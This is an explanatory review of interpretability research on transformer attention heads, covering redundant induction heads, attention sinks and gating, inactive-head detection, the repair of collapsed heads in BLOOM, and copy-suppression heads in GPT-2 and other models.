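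All eight heads in the second layer behaved to some degree like induction heads. Removing any one of them had almost no effect, except for the strongest, Head 3, whose removal lowered accuracy by a point or two. Singh and colleagues then switched off every second-layer head but one. Head 3 alone reached about 98 per cent accuracy, and several of the weaker heads also did well on their own. With only Head 3 switched off, the other seven together also reached about 98 per cent. A researcher who had only removed heads one at a time might have concluded that seven of the eight did nothing.

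Singh and colleagues describe the heads as additive, and the example of X and Y shows how additive heads can also be redundant. Each head adds some evidence for the right label to the logits, but the model is already so accurate that the last contributions hardly improve its score.

The spare heads sped up learning. When Singh and colleagues trained the network with only one second-layer head active, it always learned the task, whichever head they chose, but it took longer. So training can produce several induction heads because each one lowers the loss while the task is still hard. Once the model has nearly solved the task, strengthening or removing any one of them would barely lower the loss. The network developed this redundancy without dropout.

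The number of heads that perform the same function varies between models. Xu tested language models on sequences in which a pair of random tokens appears once and the first token later reappears, so that the correct prediction is the second. In OLMo 1B, removing two sharply specialised heads eliminated 95 per cent of the model's correct answers. Pythia 410M had 11 heads that strongly attended to the right position, and Xu had to remove all 11 to bring accuracy to zero. With all heads intact, the models' accuracy on this artificial task was only 1.0 and 3.7 per cent respectively, so the comparison is rough.

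Dividing work among heads may also help even after training. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that when attention must keep track of many relations at once, spreading a fixed number of query and key dimensions over several heads reduces interference between the relations. However, a head with too few dimensions cannot represent the relations properly. If this account is right, the same model could contain both specialised heads and heads that can be removed safely.

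### When a spare head does harm

Redundant heads may do more harm than wasting space. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which spare heads make predictions permanently worse. The model receives a list of vectors, one containing a signal and the others pure noise, and must output the vector with the signal. It has a single attention layer and outputs the plain average of what its heads retrieve.

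When the vectors have many entries, the error depends only on the attention weights. It is the sum, over all positions, of the squared difference between the average attention weight and the ideal weight, which is 1 at the right position and 0 elsewhere. Suppose there are five positions and two heads. One head puts all its attention on the right position. The other has learned nothing relevant and puts 0.2 on each position. The average weight is then 0.6 at the right position and 0.1 at each of the other four, so the error is

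0.4² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.20

The good head alone would have had an error of zero. The second head adds noise because it cannot attend to nothing.

Sagitova and colleagues considered whether the model could learn to reduce a bad head's contribution. That works if the head is bad on every input. But in some versions of the task, the signal's direction can reverse from one input to another. A head that detects the signal in one direction misses it in the other, so it helps on some inputs and adds noise on others. Sagitova and colleagues prove that in this situation neither ordinary softmax nor softmax with a fixed weight for each head can bring the error to zero, however strong the signal is.

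Two changes to the attention formula each fix this. The first adds a term to the denominator of the softmax, so that a head's weights can sum to less than one and a head with no match can contribute almost nothing. With a strong enough signal, the error of this version can approach zero. The second normalises the scores of all the heads together, so that the heads with the highest scores on each input dominate. With enough heads, this version can match the best possible predictor when the signal has a limited number of directions.

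The harm depends on the task and the model's design. Sagitova and colleagues contrast their result with earlier theoretical work on in-context regression, in which a model is given pairs of inputs and outputs in its prompt and predicts the output for a new input. In that work, redundant components become harmless in the limit the theory studies.

Real transformers can avoid this problem in several ways that the simplified model cannot. A head can attend to a token whose value vector is near zero, its OV circuit can filter out irrelevant content, and later layers can cancel its output or leave it unused. The analysis shows that a spare head can keep hurting a model's performance, but only experiments can show whether spare heads in language models do. Michel and colleagues found four encoder heads whose removal improved translation. These may be examples, but a higher BLEU score on one test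 set is weak evidence.

### How many heads do identifiable work

Xu estimates that 17 to 19 per cent of heads do identifiable specialised work, based on three language models with 124 million to 410 million parameters. Xu first ranked the heads by how varied their outputs were during training. At each saved checkpoint, Xu collected each head's outputs on 2,000 texts and calculated their participation ratio, which is about 1 if the outputs lie along one direction and higher if they spread over many. The ranking favours heads whose outputs stayed varied for much of training.

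Xu then checked whether each of the highest-ranked heads gave one of six targets at least 30 times as much attention as it would get if attention were spread evenly. The targets were the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one (the induction pattern), the previous token, an earlier copy of the current token, the first token, the current token itself, and a few tokens just before it.

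| Model | Heads with a recognised pattern | Heads examined | All heads | Share of all heads with a recognised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style model, 124M | 28 | 30 | 144 | 19.4% |
| Pythia 160M | 27 | 30 | 144 | 18.8% |
| Pythia 410M | 65 | 80 | 384 | 16.9% |

The method largely determines the size of this estimate. Xu examined 20.8 per cent of the heads in each model, so the estimate could not exceed that figure. Nearly all the examined heads matched one of the patterns, so the share had to be similar in all three models. Useful heads can also rank too low to be included. Of the 11 heads in Pythia 410M that strongly attended to the induction target, only three were among the top 30.

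The classification is also based only on where a head attends, not on what it writes, so it can't identify copy suppression or backup heads, and Xu notes that it does not screen for either. Attention to the first token counts as specialised work, although many heads with that pattern may be nearly inactive. In Pythia 410M, 20 of the 65 classified heads had this pattern. Without them, the classified share of all heads falls to 11.7 per cent.

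Xu found similar figures with a second method, which counted the heads that favoured the induction target over nearly all randomly chosen targets: 18.1 per cent for Pythia 160M and 18.5 per cent for Pythia 410M. But this method measures only one pattern, so its agreement with a count of six patterns could be a coincidence. For larger models it gave 25.8 per cent (Pythia 1B), 4.7 per cent (OLMo 1B) and 27.3 per cent (OLMoE 1B-7B), so Xu limits the claim to models of the same family and similar size. Neither result is a reason to call the remaining 80 per cent or so of heads useless, because most of them were never tested to find out what they do.

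## Heads that attend to the first token and do almost nothing

Some of the heads that Xu counted as specialised attend heavily to the first token of the text. Most large language models have many such heads, even though the first token often has no bearing on the next word. An attention sink is a token that attracts far more attention than its meaning would explain, and a sink head puts most of its attention there. Such a head usually adds very little to the residual stream on the text being processed. It may be idle on all text, or only on text where its output would not help.

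### Measuring sinks

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, gave models texts of 64 tokens and averaged the attention that each head paid to the first token:

a = (1/64) Σ αᵢ₁

The sum runs over all 64 positions i. A head counts as having a sink if a exceeds 0.3, and the sink ratio is the share of a model's heads that have one. If a head spread its attention evenly over the available tokens, a would be about 0.07.

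The sink ratio was 77 per cent for GPT-2 XL, 92 per cent for Llama 2 7B and 99 per cent for Llama 3 8B. It was still 91 per cent for Llama 3 8B when the texts were random tokens, so the pattern does not depend on meaningful text. A head that gives the first token 0.3 of its attention still has 0.7 for other tokens, and it can give the first token nearly all its attention at some positions and none at others, so these figures do not mean that 99 per cent of the heads in Llama 3 8B are idle.

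### A fixed key and a small value

A token attracts attention when its key matches the queries of later tokens. The first token's key matches most queries because it hardly changes from one text to the next. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the cause in Llama and Qwen models. The first token has nothing before it and can attend only to itself, so each attention layer applies the same kind of fixed transformation to it in every text. One or two early layers then write very large values into a few entries of its residual vector. More than 98 per cent of the tokens in each model's vocabulary produced these values when placed first, and few did so anywhere else. Layers near the end of the model cancel these values before the final prediction by writing their negatives.

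Each head's input is the residual vector divided by its length. Suppose the first token's vector has a single spike of 1,000 and its other entries are about 1. Its length is then close to 1,000, so after the division the spike is about 1 and the other entries are about 0.001. Two different words with the same spike therefore give the head almost identical inputs, and it computes nearly the same key for both. Training can then shape the head's queries to match that key.

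Gu and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B, the first token's key was shorter than the others but still got the highest score because it pointed in nearly the same direction as the queries. When they gave the model texts made of one token repeated 64 times, the sink ratio fell to zero. Every position then held the same vector, including the spike, so the first one no longer stood out.

A head that attends mostly to the first token has a small output because that token's value vector is short. In a hypothetical example, a head puts 0.95 of its attention on a first token whose value vector has length 0.1, and the remaining 0.05 on tokens whose value vectors have length 1. The weighted sum of the value vectors then has a length of at most 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145. If the head attended only to the other tokens, that length could be up to 1.

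Models can form attention sinks without spikes in their internal values. Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a different kind of normalisation, which cut the largest internal value from 3,818 to 153. But the sink ratio rose from 46 to 61 per cent.

### The case that a sink is an off switch

A head must always attend to some token, so when it has nothing useful to add, it can attend to one with a tiny value vector, which keeps its output small.

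Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) built a small task to study attention to the first token in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*. Each text was a string of characters. After most characters, the next one followed fixed probabilities that depended only on the current character. After any of three trigger characters, the next one was a copy of the character before the trigger. They trained a transformer with one head and one MLP on this task. The head attended to the previous character at a trigger and to the first token everywhere else. Removing the head ruined the copying but left the other predictions unchanged.

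Guo and colleagues found that head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B (counting from zero) attended to a variety of tokens on computer code from GitHub, but almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia articles. Zeroing its output raised the loss considerably on code and hardly at all on Wikipedia, so anyone who tested it only on Wikipedia would conclude that it did nothing. They picked this head because its two states were easy to interpret, and they describe many other heads as context-dependent in less obvious ways. We therefore can't tell from this example what share of sink heads have a second, active state.

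A head can also switch on and off from word to word. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes a head that earlier researchers found in Gemma 7B. It becomes active at apostrophes and otherwise attends to the marker at the start of the text.

Ran-Milo also proves that for some tasks a softmax head must attend to the start marker. In one such task, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a trigger, and exactly zero at every other position. If a head put noticeable weight on ordinary tokens where the output should be zero, its value matrix would have to map those tokens to vectors close to zero, whatever they contained. But the head uses the same value matrix at the trigger, so this would erase the information it needs to compute the average. The start marker has no content to average, so its value can be zero.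 Any single-layer softmax model that solves the task must therefore put nearly all its attention on the start marker at every position except the trigger. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a broader class of inputs, under mild assumptions about the geometry of the value vectors.

For models with several attention layers, Ran-Milo proves only that at least one layer must have a sink at some position. Real language models also have MLPs, and they rarely need a head's output to be exactly zero. The theorem shows that switching a head off can require a sink, but not how many of Llama's sinks exist for that reason.

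Gu and colleagues trained models of about 60 million parameters in which every head had one extra key to attend to, with its value fixed at zero. The share of heads that attended heavily to the first token fell from 18 per cent to zero, while 73 per cent attended heavily to the extra key. The validation loss barely changed (3.72 against 3.73). When they instead gave the extra key a fixed value vector that was long enough, only 1.5 per cent of heads used the key, and 26 per cent had a sink on the first token again. The heads attended wherever doing so would add least to the output, as one would expect if sinks are a way of switching heads off.

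### When a sink head is not off

Two heads can have the same attention pattern but very different effects. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues studied vision transformers, which process image patches instead of words, in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026). Some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, so heads attending to them wrote almost nothing. Other sinks, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length. Heads attending to these added a substantial, nearly identical vector to every patch, an effect the researchers call broadcasting.

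Interventions distinguished sinks with tiny values from broadcasting sinks. For sinks with tiny values, setting the value to zero made little difference to the model's final representations. Giving the sink an ordinary value disrupted them, and so did blocking attention to it, which forced the heads to attend elsewhere. For broadcasting sinks, removing the sink's contribution disrupted the representations. This is good evidence that tiny-valued sinks act as off switches, at least in vision models. Their tiny contribution doesn't matter, but the heads need somewhere to direct their attention.

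### The case that sinks are a by-product of softmax

If softmax forces heads to attend to something, removing that requirement should remove sinks. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 without making the weights sum to one. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the sink ratio fell from 45.1 to 2.5 per cent, while the validation loss rose only from 3.07 to 3.10. In the 60-million-parameter models, the same change lowered the loss slightly, from 3.73 to 3.70. When they kept the sigmoid but rescaled its weights to sum to one, sinks returned in 30 per cent of heads. So softmax's normalisation causes the sinks.

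Sun and colleagues kept softmax and added gates to a 7-billion-parameter model. A gate is a number that multiplies a head's output, so a gate near zero switches the head off. They compared gates that depend on the current residual vector with gates that depend on less information, or none.

| Gate | What the gate depends on | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.0% | 10.1 |
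| One per channel of the output | Current residual vector | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| One per head | Current residual vector | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| A single gate per token | Current residual vector | 31.2% | 10.2 |
| One per head | Nothing (fixed after training) | 41.3% | 10.1 |
| Positional gate | Position in the text | 41.1% | 10.1 |
| Token gate | The token's original embedding | 31.1% | 10.0 |

Both experiments show that a language model can predict about as well without sinks, so any explanation of sinks has to include softmax. Sinks may still be useful in the models that have them. Sun and colleagues trained each model with gates from the start, so it could learn to use a gate wherever it would otherwise have used a sink. Gates that could switch individual heads on and off according to context removed nearly all the sinks, while fixed gates left most of them. Sun and colleagues therefore interpret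 sinks as a makeshift form of gating.

Testing whether a trained model relies on its sinks requires removing them without providing a substitute. Gu and colleagues report that removing the extra keys from their trained models significantly reduced performance. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* cites earlier work in which removing the start marker badly damaged models trained with it. A model can depend on the sink token even if it could do without many of the heads that attend to it.

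An off switch may explain why a sink forms, but part of its strength seems to be a by-product of training. In the character task, Guo and colleagues found that the model had nearly finished learning after 1,000 steps, but the scores that drew attention to the first token kept growing and that token's value kept shrinking. The two changes reinforce each other. A smaller value makes the first token a safer target, so it draws more attention, which in turn pushes its value to shrink further. They also proved that, in a simplified version of the model, solutions with a weak sink and solutions with a strong one can reach the same minimum loss.

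The number of sinks in a model also depends on how it is trained, not only on softmax. Sun and colleagues trained a model with a loss that included only predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context. The sink ratio dropped from 46 to 13 per cent with no change in perplexity. They think most sinks help heads concentrate on nearby words by absorbing attention that would otherwise go to distant ones, and that training on short contexts encourages this. The ratio also depends on head size, training length and weight decay.

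Giving a model an alternative to sinks does not always remove them. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V4 has a built-in sink parameter, yet its first token can still receive substantial attention. Fesser and colleagues found that gates in their vision models eliminated the sinks with tiny values but increased the number of broadcasting sinks.

### Finding the inactive heads

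Since many sink heads are active part of the time, attention to the first token is a doubtful way of finding heads that do nothing. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared it with other signs of inactivity. They used six basic scores:

- the average attention to the first token
- how concentrated the attention is on a few tokens
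- the length of the first token's value vector
- the average length of all the value vectors
- the length of the head's output at the last position
- the average length of its output over all positions

Dividing each score by its average over the heads in the same layer gave six more scores. A head's output here is the mixture of value vectors before the head's output matrix acts on it.

The researchers tested the 12 scores for identifying inactive heads on 14 Llama, OLMo and Qwen models answering MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. For each input, they recalculated every head's score and zeroed the heads that looked inactive. They then recorded how many heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1 per cent of the intact model's.

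| Model | Heads zeroed, chosen by attention to the first token | Heads zeroed, chosen by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56% | 17.11% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.42% | 8.34% |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | 1.46% | 19.54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.25% | 7.54% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04% | 9.88% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.61% | 12.18% |

The right-hand column uses whichever score worked best for each model, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. But one score, the average length of a head's output relative to the other heads in its layer, was the best for 8 of the 14 models and among the top three for 13.

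Measuring attention to the first token misses some inactive heads, because a head can spread its attention over several tokens with small values and produce a small output without a first-token sink. It can also wrongly identify active heads as inactive if the first token's value is not small or if the remaining attention goes to tokens with large values. The measure works especially badly for the OLMo-2 models. On MMLU, only about 15 per cent of the heads in OLMo-2 7B Instruct gave the first token more than 0.077 of their attention, so few had a first-token sink by any ordinary standard. On PIQA, the threshold for the same share of heads was 0.265, and the heads above it were in different layers.

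The 12 per cent figure is the average share of heads that did nothing important on a given input. These heads could change from one question to the next, so the result does not identify 12 per cent of heads that a model never needs. Multiple-choice accuracy can also miss smaller losses in performance.

### Removing sink heads for good

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* removed a fixed set of heads, which is a harder test. It first ablated the heads of Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B one at a time. Removing a head with a strong sink consistently left MMLU accuracy close to normal, while removing other heads had more varied effects and sometimes lowered it. The strongest sinks were mostly in deeper layers. Llama also had some in its early layers, where removing heads occasionally lowered accuracy.

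It then removed the heads with the strongest sinks together. Llama-3.1-8B lost a quarter of its heads and, with them, much of its ability to predict Wikipedia text. Three other models fared better:

| Model | Heads removed | Average accuracy on eight tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8% → 64.1% | 10.21 → 11.27 | 0.10 nats |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9% → 64.3% | 17.31 → 19.87 | 0.14 nats |
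| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6% → 69.4% | 10.18 → 13.61 | 0.29 nats |

Accuracy hardly fell in the two smaller models, but a rise of 0.10 nats per token is a real loss in prediction, so these heads were doing something as a group. One possible explanation is that the study chose them by their attention on MMLU questions but measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles. A head that is idle on multiple-choice questions may be active on encyclopaedic prose, just as the head in Llama 2 7B was idle on prose and active on code. Some of the heads may also have been redundant copies, each harmless to remove alone. Recording each removed head's output on the Wikipedia text could distinguish these explanations.

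### Reinitialising collapsed heads in BLOOM

If some heads are idle on all text, retraining might make them useful. In *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, Schallon (2026) tried this on BLOOM, a family of multilingual language models. Schallon counted a head as collapsed if it gave the first token more than half of its attention, averaged over the positions in a test prompt. In four models with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, 31 to 44 per cent of heads had collapsed. Few heads were near the threshold, so moving it slightly would have barely changed these percentages.

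Schallon repaired one model, BLOOM-1b7, which has 384 heads. Schallon replaced the collapsed heads' query, key and value weights with random ones and set their output weights to zero, so that they initially added nothing, then trained only those heads. After two rounds, the number of heads that Schallon classed as healthy had risen from 242 to 379. Training the collapsed heads without first randomising their weights revived none of them in 15 passes through the data. One would expect this if the softmax passed almost no gradient to their query and key weights.

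Schallon concludes that collapsed heads are dormant and not redundant. A dormant head is plausibly not redundant, because it writes almost nothing that other components could duplicate. However, Schallon identified the heads by their attention alone, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that attention does not reliably indicate how much a head writes.

The experiment can't show that the old heads were "dormant", in the sense of having an ability that could return, because randomising their weights erased whatever they had learned. At most, it shows that new heads could form in the same places. The count of 379 healthy heads is weak evidence even for that, because a head with random weights isn't especially likely to favour the first token, so it could pass the attention test without having learned anything useful.

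Perplexity is a better measure, but the results were mixed. After repair with specially chosen texts, perplexity on those texts improved from 16.99 to 15.10, but it worsened from 21.45 to 28.76 on 12 other prompts and from 32.42 to 74.11 on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages. A second model, repaired using C4, improved to 29.30 on 50 C4 texts outside its training data, but it also did worse on the 12 prompts. Schallon interprets this as specialisation in the training material without a loss of capacity. That may be right, but training on more C4 usually makes a model better at predicting C4, with or without revived heads. Schallon reports no perplexity for a model trained on the same text with its heads left as they were.

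Schallon also randomised 14 healthy heads along with the collapsed ones, and training perplexity briefly fell further, to 12.70, before rising again. The improvement may therefore come mainly from fitting more weights to a small set of texts, rather than from repairing the collapsed heads. Schallon favours another explanation, that the original attention patterns, including the healthy ones, were not the best available. The experiment used a single random seed.

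Schallon's explanation of why the heads collapsed is also doubtful. BLOOM uses ALiBi, a method that lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance, with a different slope for each head. Schallon attributes the collapse to the steepest slopes, but the paper's figures show that the collapsed heads, which have the highest index numbers, have the shallowest ones. At a distance of 100 tokens, the penalty is 70.71 for the first head in a layer and 0.39 for the last. A steep slope would make it hard for a head to attend to the first token of a long text, so the collapsed heads may be the ones that still can. ALiBi does not seem to produce unusually many sinks either. In the small models that Gu and colleagues trained, the sink ratio was 20.8 per cent with ALiBi, 20.4 per cent with no positional method and 18.2 per cent with the rotary method that Llama uses.

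Ablating the revived heads and measuring the loss on ordinary text would test the repair more directly. If the loss did not rise, the revived heads would be as idle as they were before the repair, despite attending to different tokens.

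## Heads that push against the right answer

Some attention heads are active but seem to make the model's predictions worse. The two negative name movers that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small lower the score of "Mary" when "Mary" is the right answer. Olsson and colleagues found heads that do something similar on repeated text. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an anti-induction head attends to "sat", as an induction head would, but makes "sat" less likely. A head that only ever lowered the right answer's score would raise the loss, and gradient descent should have weakened it, so these heads may not be the malfunctions they appear to be.

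*Copy Suppression* offers one explanation for both. The researchers studied one of the negative name movers, L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero), on ordinary web text. They found that it mainly lowers the score of words the model is about to repeat, which is often the right thing to do.

### Copy suppression, step by step

The phrase "All's fair in love and" should end with "war". L10H7 helps GPT-2 small to get this right in three steps:

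1. Components in earlier layers predict "love", a word that is already in the phrase.
2. At "and", L10H7's query picks up this prediction from the residual stream, and the head attends back to "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love".

L10H7 can make "war" more likely without encoding the proverb. Suppose the earlier layers give "love" a probability of 0.60, "war" 0.20 and all other tokens 0.20 between them. If L10H7 lowers the logit of "love" by 1.5, the softmax redistributes the lost probability among the other tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities. "Love" falls to 0.25 and "war" rises to 0.37, which reduces the loss on "war" by 0.63 nats. If "love" had been the right word, the loss would have risen by 0.87 nats.

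To find out how typical this is, the researchers used OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training text. They sampled from the 5 per cent of tokens where L10H7 had the greatest effect, which accounted for half of the head's total reduction in loss. They counted a case as copy suppression if a token from the context met three conditions:

- It was among the model's ten likeliest predictions just before L10H7 acted.
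- It was one of the two tokens that the head attended to most.
- It was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

About 80 per cent of the sampled cases qualified. In one sentence, about people who picked "easy-to-guess Adobe passwords", the next word was "passwords", and the head suppressed a repeat of "Adobe".

### What the weights show

The researchers used L10H7's weights to calculate how attending only to each token in GPT-2 small's vocabulary would affect the logits of all tokens. For 84.70 per cent of tokens, the effect on the token's own logit was among the ten most negative, so attending to a token usually makes the head suppress that same token.

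The figure was similar on real text. In 78.24 per cent of cases where the head gave a token more than a tenth of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most. Sometimes the head suppressed a closely related token even more strongly, such as "prison" when it attended to "prisons". Many of the tokens it failed to suppress were function words, such as "of", "the" and "their".

A second table shows where the head attends. Each query is a token's unembedding vector, the direction that raises that token's logit, and the keys come from the tokens' representations after the first MLP. The diagonal entry was the largest in its row for 95.72 per cent of tokens. In this simplified setting, when the model is predicting "love", the head attends more to "love" than to any other token.

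GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, so in this test L10H7 might have matched each token with itself, whether or not the model was predicting it. To check this, the researchers repeated the calculation with ordinary token representations as queries. The match was much weaker, which suggests that the head responds to the model's predictions and not just to repeated tokens.

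### How much of the head this explains

The weights show what L10H7 can do, but not how much of its activity on real text is copy suppression. To measure that, the researchers designed an ablation that removes everything else the head does. This copy-suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA) restricts the head in two ways:

- **QK restriction.** At each position, the head keeps only what it takes from the 5 per cent of context tokens that the model most strongly predicts there. Averages replace the rest.
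- **OV restriction.** From each token it attends to, the head keeps only the part of its output that lies along that token's unembedding direction, and only if that part lowers the token's logit.

At "and", for example, the restricted head can still lower the logit of "love", but it can do almost nothing else. The researchers compared this with a mean ablation of the head's whole direct effect:

effect explained = 1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

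D_CSPA is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions when it is intact and its predictions when the head is restricted. D_MA is the same average with the head mean-ablated instead. If D_MA were 0.020 and D_CSPA were 0.005, copy suppression would explain 75 per cent of the effect. The actual result was 76.9 per cent, but other versions of the test gave quite different figures.

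| What the head keeps | Measure | Effect explained |
|---|---|---|
| OV restriction only | KL divergence | 81.1% |
| QK restriction only | KL divergence | 95.2% |
| Both restrictions | KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Both restrictions | Average change in loss | 82% |
| Both restrictions | Average size of the change in loss, ignoring its direction | 45% |
| Attention recalculated from unembedding directions alone | KL divergence | 25% |
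| The same, with adjustments for related words and individual tokens | KL divergence | 61% |

The two loss figures differ because helpful and harmful changes can cancel in an average. Copy suppression accounts for most of the head's net benefit, but for less than half of the head's changes to the loss on individual tokens. KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely tokens, so if the right token has a very low probability, a head can change the loss noticeably while hardly changing the divergence.

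The last two rows of the table show a gap in the explanation. The QK restriction filters L10H7's actual attention but does not explain how the head calculates it. When the researchers recalculated the attention using only the directions that represent predicted tokens, most of the effect disappeared. The head's query must therefore use other information in the residual stream, which they could not identify. They also could not say exactly when the head will suppress a token, or by how much.

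This missing information may still be about copy suppression. Even with the adjustments, the recalculated attention failed badly on 57 of 6,000 cases. In 39 of those, the real head attended most to a capitalised word, which suggests that the calculation was missing names the head would normally suppress.

The figure of 76.9 per cent also needs a baseline. When the researchers applied the same restrictions to other heads in the last three layers, many kept more than half of their effect. L10H7 scored highest, but a score above 50 per cent is not enough to show that a head mainly performs copy suppression.

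### Useful on average, harmful on a test

Ablating L10H7's direct effect raised the average loss on OpenWebText by 0.0102 nats, from about 3.03, which is an increase of about 1 per cent in perplexity. The benefit of the whole head may be a little smaller, because another negative head, L11H10, partly compensates when L10H7 is ablated.

The effect on individual tokens varies widely around this average. L10H7 harms the prediction of almost as many tokens as it helps. Most heads in the last three layers, not only negative heads, have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of tokens. Two heads, L8H10 and L9H5, harm the prediction of most tokens but still help on average.

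On the name-completion task, L10H7 lowers the score of the right answer because that answer repeats a word already in the sentence. The name movers predict "Mary", so L10H7 attends to the earlier "Mary" and lowers its score. The reduction is too small to change the model's top prediction. On repeated random tokens, induction heads predict a token from the first copy of the sequence, and L10H7 lowers that token's score too.

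If copy suppression causes both effects, a head that shows one strongly should also show the other. *Copy Suppression* compared heads from several model families, scoring each by how much it directly lowered the right answer on the two tasks. Among heads with positive scores on both, the scores were strongly correlated, and L10H7 ranked first on each. Leaving out the other heads may overstate the correlation. In Llama 2, the researchers found heads that suppress copying on ordinary text but not on repeated random tokens.

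Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found, however, that copy suppression heads improve the performance of Pythia models on the name-completion task. Both names already have high scores by the time these heads act, and the heads lower the score of the name that appears more often, which is the wrong one. Whether copy suppression helps or hurts on this task therefore depends on what the rest of the model predicts.

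In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded that these heads suppress copying in general, rather than falsehoods specifically. Ortu and colleagues had proposed that heads such as L10H7 in GPT-2 suppress false statements. In one experiment, a prompt states that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, then begins the same sentence again. Multiplying L10H7's attention to the false answer makes GPT-2 more likely to give the true one. But when Campregher, Chen and colleagues used prompts containing true statements in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, they found that strengthening the heads could suppress the true answer as well. The strength of the effect varied with the subject matter, especially in Pythia-6.9B, the larger model.

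It is less clear how far this account extends to other large models. Copy suppression heads exist in Llama 2 7B and 13B, but each has a much smaller direct effect than L10H7. *Copy Suppression* suggests that models with more heads spread copy suppression among them. On the name-completion task, the Llama models had no clear division between heads that push toward the right name and heads that push against it, so they may solve the task differently.

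### Confidence and calibration

Most heads in GPT-2 small lower the entropy of its predictions, which means they concentrate probability on fewer tokens. L10H7 spreads probability over more tokens, and its direct effect raises entropy more than any other head's.

Spreading out the predictions is useful if the model is overconfident. A model is well calibrated if the tokens it gives a 60 per cent probability are right 60 per cent of the time, and overconfident if they are right less often. L10H7 reduced overconfidence, while most other heads increased it. These measurements imply that removing L10H7 makes the model more overconfident. The researchers write that removing it makes the model underconfident, which is probably a slip.

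In the invented example, the earlier layers gave "love" a probability of 60 per cent. Lowering its logit by 1.5 reduces the average loss only if "love" is right less than about 42 per cent of the time, so if the 60 per cent estimate had been accurate, the suppression would have made predictions worse on average. Copy suppression reduces the average loss only where the earlier layers overestimate the chance of a repeat by a large enough margin.

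However, a suppressing head can make a model more confident. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with two heads to sort lists of ten numbers. On lists whose numbers were close together, one head learned to copy numbers to the output and the other to suppress them. Ablating the suppressing head left accuracy unchanged but slightly raised the loss and the entropy, so the head had been making the predictions more concentrated. They suggest that suppression adjusts confidence in whichever direction lowers the loss. Their model sorted almost perfectly, so greater confidence lowered its loss.

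The comparison with GPT-2 is loose because the sorting model's two heads are in the same layer, so the suppressing head can't respond to an earlier prediction the way L10H7 does.

### Three theories of why negative heads form

L10H7's effects in the trained model do not establish why it formed. *Copy Suppression* proposes three theories of how negative heads arise and describes them as speculative.

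The first theory is that negative heads form to reduce overconfidence. Once a token's probability is high, raising it further brings little benefit and considerable risk. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 lowers the loss by only 0.04 nats if the token is right. If it is wrong, and the other tokens shrink in proportion, the loss rises by 1.61 nats. The entropy and calibration results fit this theory, but they would also fit the others. The researchers suggest looking at checkpoints from when a negative head is forming and finding the texts where it helps most. If the theory is right, the model should have been giving the wrong token a very high probability in those texts.

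The second theory is that negative heads correct naive copying. Most words are more likely to appear in a text if they have already appeared, so early heads might learn to copy them indiscriminately. A later head could then learn to suppress the wrong copies, such as the one in the "love and love" error. The researchers propose testing this theory by checking whether negative heads appear at about the same time as copying by other heads.

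The third theory applies to models that use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. In such a model, the current token's embedding remains in the residual stream and tends to raise that token's logit, making the model more likely to predict "love" right after "love". A negative head could cancel this effect. The strongest examples the researchers found were in GPT-2 small and Stanford's versions of GPT-2, all of which share the matrix. If the theory is right, negative heads should often attend to the current token early in training.

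The third theory cannot be the whole explanation, because *Copy Suppression* also found a weaker form of the behaviour in Pythia models, which have separate matrices. Those models were trained without dropout, so copy suppression does not require dropout either.

The head's failure to suppress function words doesn't help choose between the theories. Words such as "the" tend to have short unembedding vectors, which may make predictions of them less confident and weaken their tendency to predict themselves. One occurrence of "the" is also weak evidence about whether it will appear again, so there is less naive copying to correct.

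### What checkpoints add

Later studies of Pythia's checkpoints give some support to the naive-copying theory. Tigges and colleagues found that copy suppression heads and name movers develop over a similar period, after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens of training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) looked more closely at the order in which they develop.

Early in training, Pythia models go through a phase in which they choose the wrong name more often than the right one. In Pythia 160M, accuracy in a choice between the two names fell to 31.7 per cent at step 2,000, well below chance, before recovering. The same dip appeared in nine other training runs of that model size. The model's loss on ordinary text kept falling throughout, so it did not reveal the temporary failure on this task.

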